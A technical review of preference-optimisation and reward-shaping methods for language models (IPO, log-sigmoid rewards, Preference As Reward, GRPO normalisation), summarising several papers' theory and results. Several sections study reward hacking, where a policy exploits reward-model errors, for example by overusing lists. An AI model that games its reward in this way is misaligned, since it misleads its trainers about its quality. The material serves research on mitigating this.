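Rho describes this as giving every pair the same target, an implicit-reward gap of one half. This target enlarges smaller true gaps and shrinks larger ones. The description fits a pair considered in isolation with only one label. When raters disagree, or when the network shares information among similar pairs, conflicting labels shrink the gap, so IPO can still separate close preferences from clear ones.

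In the toy problem with three answers, a, b and c, the exact IPO solution with a uniform reference gives them probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23% at λ = 1, and 96%, 3% and 0.1% at λ = 0.1.

Another of Azar and colleagues' toy problems, with four answers, is harder to interpret. The fourth answer beats each of the others 75% of the time. The first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the other two 75% of the time. At λ = 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth answer and DPO the first, which Azar and colleagues attribute to the lopsided 99% preference. But if all pairs are equally common, this cannot be DPO's exact optimum, because the logistic loss ranks answers by average win rate, which is 69% for the fourth answer and 50% for the first. The result may instead come from how the experiment sampled pairs or from incomplete training.

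RLHF and IPO rank answers identically, by their average win rates against μ, if data is unlimited, each answer's score can be set independently, and finite scores minimise the logistic loss. They differ in how far apart they place the answers.

### Three rewards compared

Suppose every answer faces the same fixed opponent. In one pair of answers, the worse one beats it 50% of the time and the better one 60%. In a second pair, they beat it 99% and 99.9% of the time. The table shows the factor by which training multiplies the odds of producing the better answer rather than the worse one. In the last two columns, λ is set separately for each reward so that the improvement from 50% to 60% always gives a factor of 1.5.

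| Reward | 0.5 to 0.6, at λ = 1 | 0.99 to 0.999, at λ = 1 | λ that makes the first factor 1.5 | 0.99 to 0.999, at that λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1.5 | 10.1 | 1 | 10.1 |
| log p | 1.2 | 1.009 | 0.45 | 1.02 |
| p | 1.105 | 1.009 | 0.25 | 1.04 |

Win probabilities lie between 0 and 1, while log-odds are unbounded, so the same λ restrains the policy much more when the reward is p. The columns for λ = 1 therefore don't fairly compare how strongly each reward trains the policy, and a developer who switches rewards has to choose λ again.

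No choice of λ removes the difference in shape, however. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% counts for much more than one from 50% to 60% under log-odds, but for much less under the other two rewards. Near certainty, the data are rarely enough to estimate the true win probability accurately, so log-odds give the most weight to the differences that the reward model predicts least reliably.

### The choice of opponent

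Under Bradley–Terry, changing the opponent shifts every answer's log-odds reward by the same amount, so the differences between answers stay the same. When the reward is p, those differences depend on the opponent. Against a weak opponent, two answers may win 99% and 99.9% of the time, so their rewards differ by only 0.009. Against an opponent whose score lies halfway between theirs, they win 24% and 76% of the time, and the factor exp(reward difference/λ) at λ = 1 rises from 1.009 to 1.68.

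The choice of opponents can even change which answer comes first. Suppose 51% of raters prefer A to B, 51% prefer A to C, and 99% prefer B to C. If the three answers are equally common opponents, B has an average win rate of 66% and A only 51%, so IPO favours B, although a majority prefers A to each alternative. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that no fixed opponent distribution μ avoids such cases for all possible preferences. A μ chosen to suit the preferences, with more weight on popular answers, can put the majority's favourite first. IPO ranks answers correctly whatever μ is if preferences are stronger between answers further apart in the ranking, as they are under the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models.

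A drawback of popular opponents is that they can also widen the gaps between the best answers and make the policy less varied. Chen and colleagues show that when each round's policy supplies the next round's answers and reference, this feedback can make the policy oscillate or collapse onto a few answers.

Calandriello and colleagues study IPO when both answers always come from the current policy. They prove that this online version has the same average update as a policy playing against itself in a game where the payoff is the win probability minus a KL penalty. Training can settle only at the game's Nash equilibrium, a policy that is the best response to itself.

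In their experiment, a 770-million-parameter model learned to summarise articles, and PaLM 2 judged the results. Online IPO's summaries beat online DPO's 61% of the time and ordinary RLHF's 79%. DPO's problem with 0-or-1 labels cannot explain its loss to IPO, because a preference model supplied a probability for each pair. The comparison with RLHF was uneven because the researchers took the RLHF policy after 10,000 training steps, then chose the other methods' checkpoints, from up to 30,000 steps, by how well they did against it. IPO and DPO behaved similarly at small λ, but IPO's win rate fell much faster as λ grew. This is expected from the table, since the same λ restrains IPO more.

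In a game without a KL penalty, the choice of Ψ affects whether the policy gives only answers from the Smith set, the smallest group of answers whose members each beat every answer outside the group by a majority. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines this for a policy that maximises its average Ψ(p) against the strongest possible opponent. If Ψ is continuous at 1/2, the policy is guaranteed to give only answers from the Smith set exactly when Ψ(p) + Ψ(1 − p) is the same for every p and Ψ(p) is below Ψ(1/2) whenever p is below 1/2. Both p and log-odds meet these conditions.

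With log p as the payoff, the sum log p + log(1 − p) falls as a preference becomes more lopsided. Suppose three answers form a cycle in which each beats the next 90% to 10%, and all three beat a fourth answer 60% to 40%. Always giving the fourth answer is then a solution, although a majority prefers any of the other three. Each of those three loses badly to one of the others, and the logarithm of a 10% win rate is so low that a steady 40% scores better.

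### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, arrive at log p by asking what the trained policy should look like. They call an answer good if a rater would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. The ideal policy then gives the answers that the reference policy would give if it gave only good ones. By Bayes' rule, its probabilities are proportional to

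π₀(y) × P(good | y)

Raising the second factor to the power 1/λ makes the strength adjustable. For the exponential solution to match this, the reward has to be log P(good | y). Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is

u(y) = log σ(r(y) − r_ref)

where r_ref is the reference answer's score. The paper calls this the log-sigmoid-centred transformation. It is the choice Ψ(p) = log p with a single opponent for each prompt.

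The derivation also gives λ a concrete meaning. Suppose a developer draws answers from the reference policy, shows each one to a random rater next to the reference answer, and keeps it only if the rater prefers it. The kept answers have the same distribution as answers from the optimal policy at λ = 1. To match the optimal policy at λ = 0.1, the developer would keep an answer only if ten independent raters all preferred it.

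Subtracting r_ref is essential because it removes the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, which would otherwise change where an answer falls on the log-sigmoid curve. Far below the reference score, the curve is almost straight, and each extra point of score adds about one point of reward, as in ordinary RLHF. The slope falls to 0.5 at the reference score, 0.12 two points above it, and 0.02 four points above it. The policy therefore gains more reward from improving a poor answer than from improving a good one by the same amount.

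If r_ref is very high, nearly all answers lie on the straight part, and the method reduces to ordinary RLHF. If it is very low, the reward levels off before the answers are any good. Wang and colleagues recommend setting r_ref to the 85th percentile of the reference policy's scores for the prompt. To estimate it, they sampled 64 answers to each training prompt and trained models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the scores.

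### Adding rewards for several properties

Rewarding the logarithm of the probability is useful when answers should be both helpful and harmless. If raters judge the two properties independently for a given answer, the chance that it is good on both is the product of the two chances. Adding the two log probabilities gives the logarithm of that product, so the sum rewards answers that are good on both properties, whereas adding the raw scores lets a strength in one make up for a weakness in the other.

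Wang and colleagues compare two answers. The first beats the reference answer 90% of the time on each property. The second wins 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. The raw log-odds add up to 4.39 for both answers, so at λ = 1 training leaves the odds between them unchanged. The chance of being good on both properties is 0.81 for the first answer and about 0.45 for the second, so training on the transformed rewards multiplies the odds by 1.8 in favour of the first. Transforming two scores before adding them can also change which answer best-of-N sampling picks, although transforming a single score cannot.

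In experiments published in 2024, Wang and colleagues used PPO to train the smallest PaLM 2 model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with reward models of 220 million parameters. They ran each reward at many values of λ and compared the resulting policies at equal KL divergence from the reference. Policies trained on the transformed reward won more often at every level of divergence, for both helpfulness and harmlessness, whether the judge was a prompted PaLM 2 model or a larger reward model. The larger reward model learned from the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it could share some of their errors.

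At matched divergence, the transformed reward produced fewer very low and very high scores. The policies also formatted helpful answers as lists less often and told users to consult a professional less often, two habits that the reward models scored highly. Centring the score without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as the theory predicts, and applying the log-sigmoid with r_ref fixed at 0 for every prompt made results worse.

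For the combined goal, an answer counted as a win only if it beat the reference policy's median on both properties. Adding transformed rewards outperformed the best weighted sum of raw scores in both best-of-N sampling and RLHF. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain in best-of-N and low-divergence RLHF mainly to how the rewards combine, because the policy there stays too close to the reference to exploit the reward model much. In RLHF, the advantage was much larger at high divergence, where the policy trained on raw scores deteriorated.

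### Preference As Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave out the logarithm. Preference As Reward (PAR) samples M answers from the reference policy, compares the new answer's score with each of theirs, and uses the average sigmoid as the reward:

reward(y) = (1/M) × [σ(r(y) − r(y₁)) + … + σ(r(y) − r(y_M))]

Each term is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a rater would prefer y to one of the sampled answers. As M grows, the average approaches the predicted win probability against the reference policy. This limit is g(y) for Ψ(p) = p and μ = π₀, with predicted probabilities in place of true ones. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise writes the IPO objective as RLHF with the expected win probability against the reference policy as its reward. PAR is therefore IPO's objective with a learned preference model,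 optimised by reinforcement learning instead of by minimising a squared error on labels.

PAR's reward exactly equals IPO's in one ideal case, where the preference data consist of random pairs from the reference policy and the reward model can score every answer freely. The logistic fit then reproduces each answer's average win rate, even when the preferences contain cycles that Bradley–Terry scores cannot represent.

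Each sampled opponent gives an unbiased estimate of the average, so a smaller M adds noise but doesn't change the expected reward. This may explain why Fu and colleagues got similar results with one reference answer and with ten. Using σ(r(y)), with no reference answers, worked much worse.

They chose the sigmoid because it is bounded, rises fastest where training starts, and then levels off. They argue that very large rewards make the predictions of PPO's critic network unstable. They also tried steeper sigmoids, the hyperbolic tangent and a polynomial of similar shape. All worked about equally well on centred scores, and worse on uncentred ones. With a bounded function that rose slowly at first and faster later, the policy learned more slowly and its win rate declined late in training.

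### The comparison on Gemma2-2B

In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, with PPO on about 33,000 prompts. They compared five transformations of the reward against PPO with the untransformed reward and against three methods that change the reward model itself. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 against the model before PPO, judged by DeepSeek-V3. For the last column, they chose each method's checkpoint by its win rate on a separate test set.

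| Method | After one epoch | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Untransformed score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Subtract the running mean, divide by the standard deviation | 0.03% | 69.9% |
| Clip to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Min-max: rescale the running range to 0–1 | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Log-sigmoid, 85th percentile as reference | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |
| Average the weights of five reward models | 60.7% | 70.0% |
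| Separate length from quality in the reward model | 0.0% | 69.0% |
| Penalise large scores when training the reward model | 0.0% | 69.4% |

After one epoch, PAR was the best method and several others had collapsed completely. But every method had reached a win rate of 69% to 72% at some checkpoint. PAR's chosen checkpoint scored 1.4 points below its final one, so differences of this size among the best checkpoints mean little. In this experiment, PAR made it less important to stop at the right moment but did not produce a better policy than early stopping, which Fu and colleagues list as a limitation. With Llama 3 8B and Anthropic's helpfulness data, even PAR's win rate fell towards the end of training.

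The min-max result suggests that much of PAR's benefit comes from making the reward smaller. Min-max rescaling shrank a score range of 10 to a range of 1, a linear change that is equivalent at the optimum to multiplying λ by 10. This raised the final win rate from almost zero to within 4 points of PAR's. When Fu and colleagues raised λ from 0.01 to 0.1 for untransformed PPO, the win rate also improved. PAR still did better than this run at a similar average score, which suggests that the shape of the curve helps too.

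### Why the two papers disagree about log-sigmoid

The log-sigmoid reward did better than the raw score at every divergence in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but in Fu and colleagues' table it ended slightly worse than the untrained model. The two papers use different models and data, and they also compare policies differently. Wang and colleagues tuned λ separately for each reward and compared policies that had moved equally far from the reference. They note that the transformed reward needs a smaller λ than the raw score to reach the same divergence. Fu and colleagues list a single λ of 0.005 in their training details, and their final comparison takes each policy after the same amount of training, regardless of its divergence from the reference.

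At λ = 0.005, the KL penalty hardly limits any of these methods. Even with PAR, whose reward never exceeds 1, training can still multiply the odds between two answers by up to exp(200). The results after one epoch therefore depend mostly on how fast each reward changes the policy, and on whether those changes slow before the policy starts to exploit the reward model's errors.

The log-sigmoid reward flattens at higher scores than PAR's sigmoid does, because its centre is the 85th percentile of the reference policy's scores. At the same distance far above their centres, the two functions have nearly the same slope. Suppose the reference policy's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and PAR uses one reference answer with an average score. For a new answer 4 points above the average, the slope is 0.018 under PAR and 0.049 under the log-sigmoid, almost three times as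 steep.

The curves also differ at low scores. Four points below the centre, the log-sigmoid's slope is 0.98 and the sigmoid's is 0.018. The log-sigmoid has no lower limit, so very poor answers can still produce the large rewards that Fu and colleagues blame for instability. The same property means training can keep improving poor answers, which PAR gives almost no incentive to improve. The late decline is more consistent with the higher centre than with this difference at low scores, because by then most answers score well above the reference policy's.

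The log-sigmoid's best checkpoint had the highest win rate, at 72.2%. The lead is too small to show that the log-sigmoid is better, but it is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that the transformation works well at a suitable distance from the reference. A fairer test would tune λ for both rewards and compare them at equal divergence, which neither paper does.

### The best place for the centre

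*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives the best curve for a reward that must stay between 0 and a limit B. The derivation assumes that the true value of each answer is known and that the policy responds with the usual exponential solution. Under these assumptions, the reward that gives users the highest average value is a step function that assigns B to every answer whose value is above a threshold m and 0 to every answer below it. The best threshold equals the trained policy's average value.

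For example, take three equally likely answers with values 0, 1 and 2, and let B = 2 and λ = 1. Using these values as the rewards gives an average value of 1.58. Rewarding only the best answer raises the average to 1.68, which is also the threshold. The middle answer's probability falls from 24% to 11%, but the worst answer's rises from 9% to 11%, because the step gives both the same reward.

The limit B is needed because the average value does not include the KL penalty. Without B, the best strategy would be to make the reward for the best answer infinite. Wang and colleagues prove that the policy's divergence from the reference is at most proportional to B/λ, so B limits how far the policy can move.

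With a step function, a small error in the score can change an answer's reward from 0 to B. The paper therefore replaces the step with B × σ(α(r(y) − m)), where α sets the steepness and m is the threshold. This is PAR's curve with a higher centre, the average score after training instead of before it. The threshold can be estimated from ten answers by the untrained model.

They tested it on Qwen3-8B without changing the model's weights, using two methods that adjust token probabilities while the model writes. These are the average rewards on questions from Reddit:

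| Reward used for guidance | Reward-guided search | Controlled decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Untransformed score | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| Score capped at B | 3.29 | 2.96 |
| Sigmoid centred on the untrained model's average | 3.30 | 3.18 |
| Sigmoid centred on m | 3.40 | 3.37 |

The higher centre did best with both methods, but the reward model that guided the answers also scored them. In separate comparisons judged by GPT-4, the method won or tied against the untransformed score 59% to 75% of the time. Counting ties as successes inflates these figures, so both sides can exceed 50%. Wang and colleagues did not train a policy with this reward and leave that to future work.

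## Normalising rewards before the policy update

Most training code shifts or rescales the reward model's scores before updating the policy. This normalisation can mean subtracting a constant, dividing by a standard deviation measured over the course of training, or dividing by the standard deviation of the scores for one prompt's group of answers. Subtraction rarely changes what the policy learns. Either division changes how far a given score difference moves the policy, and dividing by the group's standard deviation changes it by a different amount for each prompt.

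### Shifting and rescaling

Subtracting the same constant from all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the optimal policy, as Rafailov and colleagues proved. It doesn't change the average training step either. A policy-gradient method such as PPO or GRPO moves the weights in proportion to the score times the gradient of log π(y). That gradient averages to zero over answers sampled from the policy, so subtracting a constant from the scores has no effect on average.

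Subtracting the average score reduces noise in the updates. If two answers score 10 and 11, training on the raw scores makes whichever answer is sampled more likely, by almost the same amount, so a preference for the better one emerges only over many samples. After subtracting 10.5, the scores are −0.5 and 0.5, and every sample shifts probability toward the better answer.

Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation S applies the same divisor to all prompts at any given time, so a prompt with large score differences still counts for more than one with small differences. Dividing by S gives the same optimal policy as multiplying the KL coefficient λ by S. However, S changes during training, and if it falls from 2 to 1, the KL penalty becomes half as strong relative to the original scores. This normalisation did not prevent the collapse in Fu and colleagues' comparison of reward transformations.

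GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group instead, which in effect gives each prompt its own λ. The table shows which changes to the scores affect each method's outcome. Online DPO here means sampling two answers from the current policy, labelling the higher-scoring one as chosen, and taking a DPO step on the pair.

| Method | Add a constant to one prompt's scores | Multiply all scores by a constant | Apply an increasing curve to all scores |
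|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, raw scores | Not at the optimum | Yes | Yes |
| PPO, running standard deviation | Only by changing the divisor | No | Yes |
| GRPO | No | No | Only if a group has three or more different scores |
| GRPO without the division | No | Yes | Yes |
| Best-of-N | No | No | No |
| Online DPO | No | No | No |

In PPO, a shift in the scores can still disturb training until the second network has learned to predict it. Shifting the scores for one prompt also widens the spread of scores across prompts, which increases the running standard deviation and so shrinks the reward for every prompt. The entries for online DPO hold only if the higher-scoring response in a pair is always treated as the winner. If the reward model instead supplies a win probability for each pair, as in Calandriello and colleagues' experiments, the scale and spacing of the scores matter again.

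### Why an accurate reward model can train slowly

Best-of-N needs only a correct ranking, but Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that policy-gradient training can be very slow even when the reward model ranks every pair correctly.

Their theorem concerns reward variance, the variance of the scores that the reward model gives to the policy's own answers to a prompt. It equals half the average squared score difference between two sampled answers. If V is the average reward variance at the start of training, the time until the policy's expected reward has risen by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

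V^(−1/3)

Dividing V by 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to both the true reward and the learned one, however accurately the reward model ranks answers.

If all the likely answers have nearly the same score, moving probability between them barely changes the average score, so the gradient is close to zero. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are small too, which keeps the gradient from growing quickly and so rules out a slow start followed by a rapid climb.

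For example, suppose a policy almost always gives one of three answers, and the reward model scores them 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502. If that order is right, the reward model's accuracy on them is perfect, but V is less than a millionth. A reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can raise the true reward faster if it scores one good answer far above all the others and the policy already gives that answer reasonably often. Razin and colleagues prove this for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer. All their theorems assume exact gradients, very small steps and training without GRPO's division.

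To test the theory, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that subtracts the other answers' average score from each answer's score but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward. They used it to label pairs of answers for training five new reward models, which differed in the share of pairs that came from the policy rather than the UltraFeedback dataset. A sixth reward model kept ArmoRM's ranking but moved the scores closer together. They put all the rewards on a common scale before measuring variance.

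| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

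Training on the squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model could raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, for an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations rest on only a handful of rewards, including one that the researchers designed to be accurate but produce slow progress. The researchers also note that accuracy does not always correlate negatively with progress.

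Accuracy mattered more later in training. With the learned reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also typically reached a given true reward with less KL divergence from the initial policy.

Variance also depends on the policy. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed between policies. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest gains in the reward it assigned, but these gains didn't carry over to the true reward.

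Llama 2's margins hardly changed accuracy but pushed scores apart. The theorem suggests that this could also speed up policy training if it widens the score gaps between answers the policy is likely to give.

### What remains after GRPO's division

If GRPO samples two answers with scores of 1.00 and 1.01, their mean is 1.005 and their standard deviation is 0.005, so the normalised scores, called advantages, are −1 and 1. Scores of 1 and 9 have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 4, so they also give −1 and 1, and the size of the difference is lost. Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which gives ±0.71 in both cases. Most implementations also add a tiny constant to the divisor, which matters only when the scores are almost identical.

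With three answers, normalising preserves the relative spacing of the scores. Scores of 0, 1 and 5 become −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39, while scores of 0, 4 and 5 become −1.39, 0.46 and 0.93. Training pushes the middle answer down in the first group and up in the second. But normalising still removes the overall size of the differences, so scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.05 give the same advantages as 0, 1 and 5.

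When GRPO samples two answers per prompt, normalising their rewards discards much of the information about preference strength that margins or payment amounts can add to a reward model. Even if the reward model has learned that dangerous medical advice is far worse than a spelling error, the normalised rewards for the better and worse answers are equally far apart in both cases.

The division also removes the cause of the slow start in Razin and colleagues' theorem, because even a tiny score difference now produces a full-sized step. The larger step is useful unless the difference is noise, in which case it does harm.

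The loss of scale also affects where training ends. GRPO's loss contains the KL penalty as a separate term, which the division leaves alone. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, the reference policy gives them equally often, and the groups are large. Let q be the policy's probability of giving the better answer. Setting the average update to zero gives

log(q / (1 − q)) = 1 / (λ √(q(1 − q)))

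The score difference has cancelled out, so at λ = 2 training settles at q = 76% whether the scores differ by 0.01 or by 8. Without the division, q would be 50.1% in the first case and 98.2% in the second. Below λ ≈ 1.5, the equation has no solution, and training keeps pushing q towards 1. With real groups, the push from the reward disappears whenever all the sampled answers are the same.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

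When a program checks answers, the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let p now stand for the policy's chance of answering a prompt correctly. The average reward is p and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). With large groups, GRPO's average step on the prompt is therefore

∇p / √(p(1 − p))

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, point out that dividing the gradient of p by √(p(1 − p)) gives the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p), whose derivative with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). Leaving the KL penalty aside, GRPO therefore maximises the average of 2·arcsin(√p) over prompts, whereas training without the division maximises the average of p.

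Other weightings correspond to other functions. Sampling until enough correct answers appear, then training only on those, maximises log p. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation gives approximately the log-odds. ΨPO can apply these same functions to a rater's win probability, but here they apply to the policy's success rate on a prompt, so they change the balance between prompts. The table shows how quickly each objective rises with p.

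| Chance of a correct answer | p | 2·arcsin(√p) | log p | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 101 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 3.3 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 101 |

GRPO thus gives extra weight to prompts that the policy nearly always or almost never gets right. In small groups, this effect is much weaker than in the table. At p = 0.01, all eight answers in a group are wrong 92% of the time, and such a group gives no learning signal. Davis and Recht also derive a formula for finite groups. With eight answers, it gives a prompt at p = 0.01 only 1.4 times the weight of one at p = 0.5, compared with 5 times in the limit of large groups.

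Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions over p itself. With only one prompt, they all increase and decrease together. With many prompts, they still share an optimum if the policy can answer every prompt correctly. The choice matters when improving the policy on one prompt makes it worse on another, or when training stops early, and both are common in practice.

### Evidence that the division amplifies noise

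A learned reward model's scores contain errors, and dividing by a small standard deviation enlarges those errors. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models each score as true quality plus independent noise, so the variance of scores within a group is the variance in quality plus the variance of the noise.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 on two prompts, and the answers' true quality has a standard deviation of 1 on the first and 0.05 on the second. Dividing each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation leaves the first prompt with a signal of 0.98 and noise of 0.20, and the second with a signal of 0.24 and noise of 0.97. The second prompt's noise is now almost five times as large. The division gives the prompt with the worse signal-to-noise ratio much more influence on the shared network, although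 it leaves the ratio on each prompt unchanged.

Li and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, using 10,000 prompts from real chats, eight answers per prompt and a Bradley–Terry reward model. They compared GRPO and two methods that also reward diversity. One of these rewards unusual word sequences, and the other, Darling, rewards differences in meaning. They used GPT-4o as the judge for the win rates. The last column shows how many of the model's sampled answers to a prompt differed in meaning.

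| Reward | Division | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | Yes | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| Quality only | No | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Quality and unusual wording | Yes | 48.5% | 65.3% | 2.79 |
| Quality and unusual wording | No | 53.8% | 71.9% | 3.59 |
| Quality and different meaning | Yes | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| Quality and different meaning | No | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

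Removing the division improved eight of the nine results. The ninth, on Arena-Hard, fell by 0.9 points, well within that benchmark's margin of error of about 3 to 4 points. Removing the division made little difference on maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards, which fits the explanation because those rewards contain no noise. But it also changes the size of the reward relative to any KL penalty, so some of the gain could come from a different effective λ. A comparison at equal KL divergence would separate the two effects.

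Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, provide related theory for agents, models that act over several turns. They prove that, without the division, the average step on a prompt is at most proportional to the square root of its reward variance. They also bound the ratio of this step to its sampling noise. If G is the number of answers in the group,

signal-to-noise ratio ≤ √(G × total reward variance / noise variance)

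This bound can't show that noise dominates when the variance is low. The total variance in its numerator includes the noise, so the right-hand side can never fall below √G, which is 4 for a group of 16. The same proof works with only the variance of the noise-free reward in the numerator, and that version falls to zero when all the answers are equally good. Neither version analyses the division, so the claim that the division amplifies noise depends on Li and colleagues' argument.

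The experiments in "RAGEN-2" show that a model learns less from prompts with low reward variance. Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, in four runs. At every step, they ranked the prompts by reward variance, and each run used a different quarter of the ranking. The success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%, from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest.

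Keeping only the prompts that accounted for most of the reward variance in each batch raised the average peak success rate across four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5% with PPO and from 67.5% to 71.2% with GRPO. Dropping low-variance prompts also prevents GRPO from amplifying their noise, while still letting it divide by the standard deviation for the remaining prompts.

One result in the same paper conflicts with Li and colleagues' account. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, averaged 55.8% without filtering, compared with GRPO's 67.5%. Nearly the whole gap came from FrozenLake, a game on slippery ice, where Dr. GRPO scored 23.2% and GRPO 70.9%. Random slips make the rewards in this game noisy, so by that account removing the division should have helped. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the division, because Dr. GRPO also changes how the loss treats the length of an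 answer.

### The division as an adaptive step size

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, argue that dividing by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards helps because prompts tolerate different step sizes. A large step can overshoot where the objective curves sharply, because the gradient changes quickly as the weights move. For right-or-wrong rewards, they prove that a prompt's curvature is at most proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a right answer. Over the distance one GRPO step covers, a similar bound is proportional to the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by the standard deviation therefore produces larger steps on prompts where the objective is flatter.

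Under their assumptions, GRPO has a better convergence guarantee than training without dividing by the standard deviation if that standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. If every prompt had the same success rate, that rate would have to be below 20% or above 80%. The proof assumes exact gradients, a single correct answer per prompt and no interference between prompts. Ge and colleagues found that gradients from different prompts were nearly independent early in training but less so later.

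The experiment compared three versions of the update on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 maths model, with eight answers per prompt and three runs each. All versions used the learning rate that worked best without division. GSM8K contains grade-school maths problems, and MATH contains harder ones.

| Divisor | GSM8K, easy | GSM8K, hard | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the group | 97.2% | 87.1% | 58.3% |
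| Standard deviation of the mini-batch | 96.1% | 85.3% | 55.7% |
| None | 95.1% | 84.2% | 54.1% |

The advantage appeared in the middle of training, once success rates had spread out across prompts. Results varied by 0.4 to 1.5 points between runs, so the lead over not dividing is fairly convincing, but the lead over the mini-batch version is less certain.

The advantage disappeared with a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve 68% of its training problems. Averaged over the last evaluations, accuracy on those problems was 85.9% with division by the group's standard deviation, 85.4% with division by the mini-batch's, and 86.1% with no division. The standard deviation across runs was 0.6 points. After training on a harder set, the model with group division scored about 6 points higher on a held-out competition benchmark than the one with no division, but this was a single run.

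Ge and colleagues explain why the effect can be small. In a group of eight answers with at least one right and one wrong, the standard deviation lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it can change the relative weight of two prompts by a factor of at most 1.5. The optimiser, AdamW, largely cancels any factor that all prompts share. In the 7-billion-parameter run, most groups were entirely right and provided no learning signal, and the remaining prompts had similar success rates.

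Sampling prompts in proportion to their estimated standard deviation did slightly better in that run, at 87.1%. Like the filtering in "RAGEN-2", this uses less computation on prompts whose answers all receive the same reward.

These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues. With exact right-or-wrong rewards, a low standard deviation means that the policy almost always succeeds or almost always fails, and the rare exception is informative. With a learned reward model, a low standard deviation may mean only that the answers are about equally good and that the remaining differences in score are mostly error. Learned scores can also have an arbitrarily small standard deviation, so the limit of 1.5 doesn't apply, and dividing by the standard deviation can reweight prompts much more strongly.

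### Normalising several rewards separately

Developers often add several rewards together, such as one for a correct answer and one for the right format. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation after the rewards are added, it can't distinguish an answer that is better in one respect from an answer that is better in two. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers and two right-or-wrong rewards. With the sample standard deviation, total rewards of 0 and 1 produce advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, and so do totals of 0 and 2.

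GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding them. In the first case, one reward differs between the two answers and contributes ±0.71, while the other is the same for both and contributes nothing. In the second, each reward contributes ±0.71, for a total of ±1.41. GDPO then divides the sums by their standard deviation across the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

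Liu and colleagues also say that GDPO can learn from three answers with rewards of 1, 1, 0 on one measure and 0, 0, 1 on the other. This is incorrect when the two rewards have equal weight, because their normalised values are opposites and add up to zero for every answer. GRPO also gives every answer zero, because the total rewards are equal.

The main test trained Qwen 2.5 models to call software tools. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. The researchers used 4,000 training examples, four answers per prompt and 100 training steps. These are averages over five runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

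| Method | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

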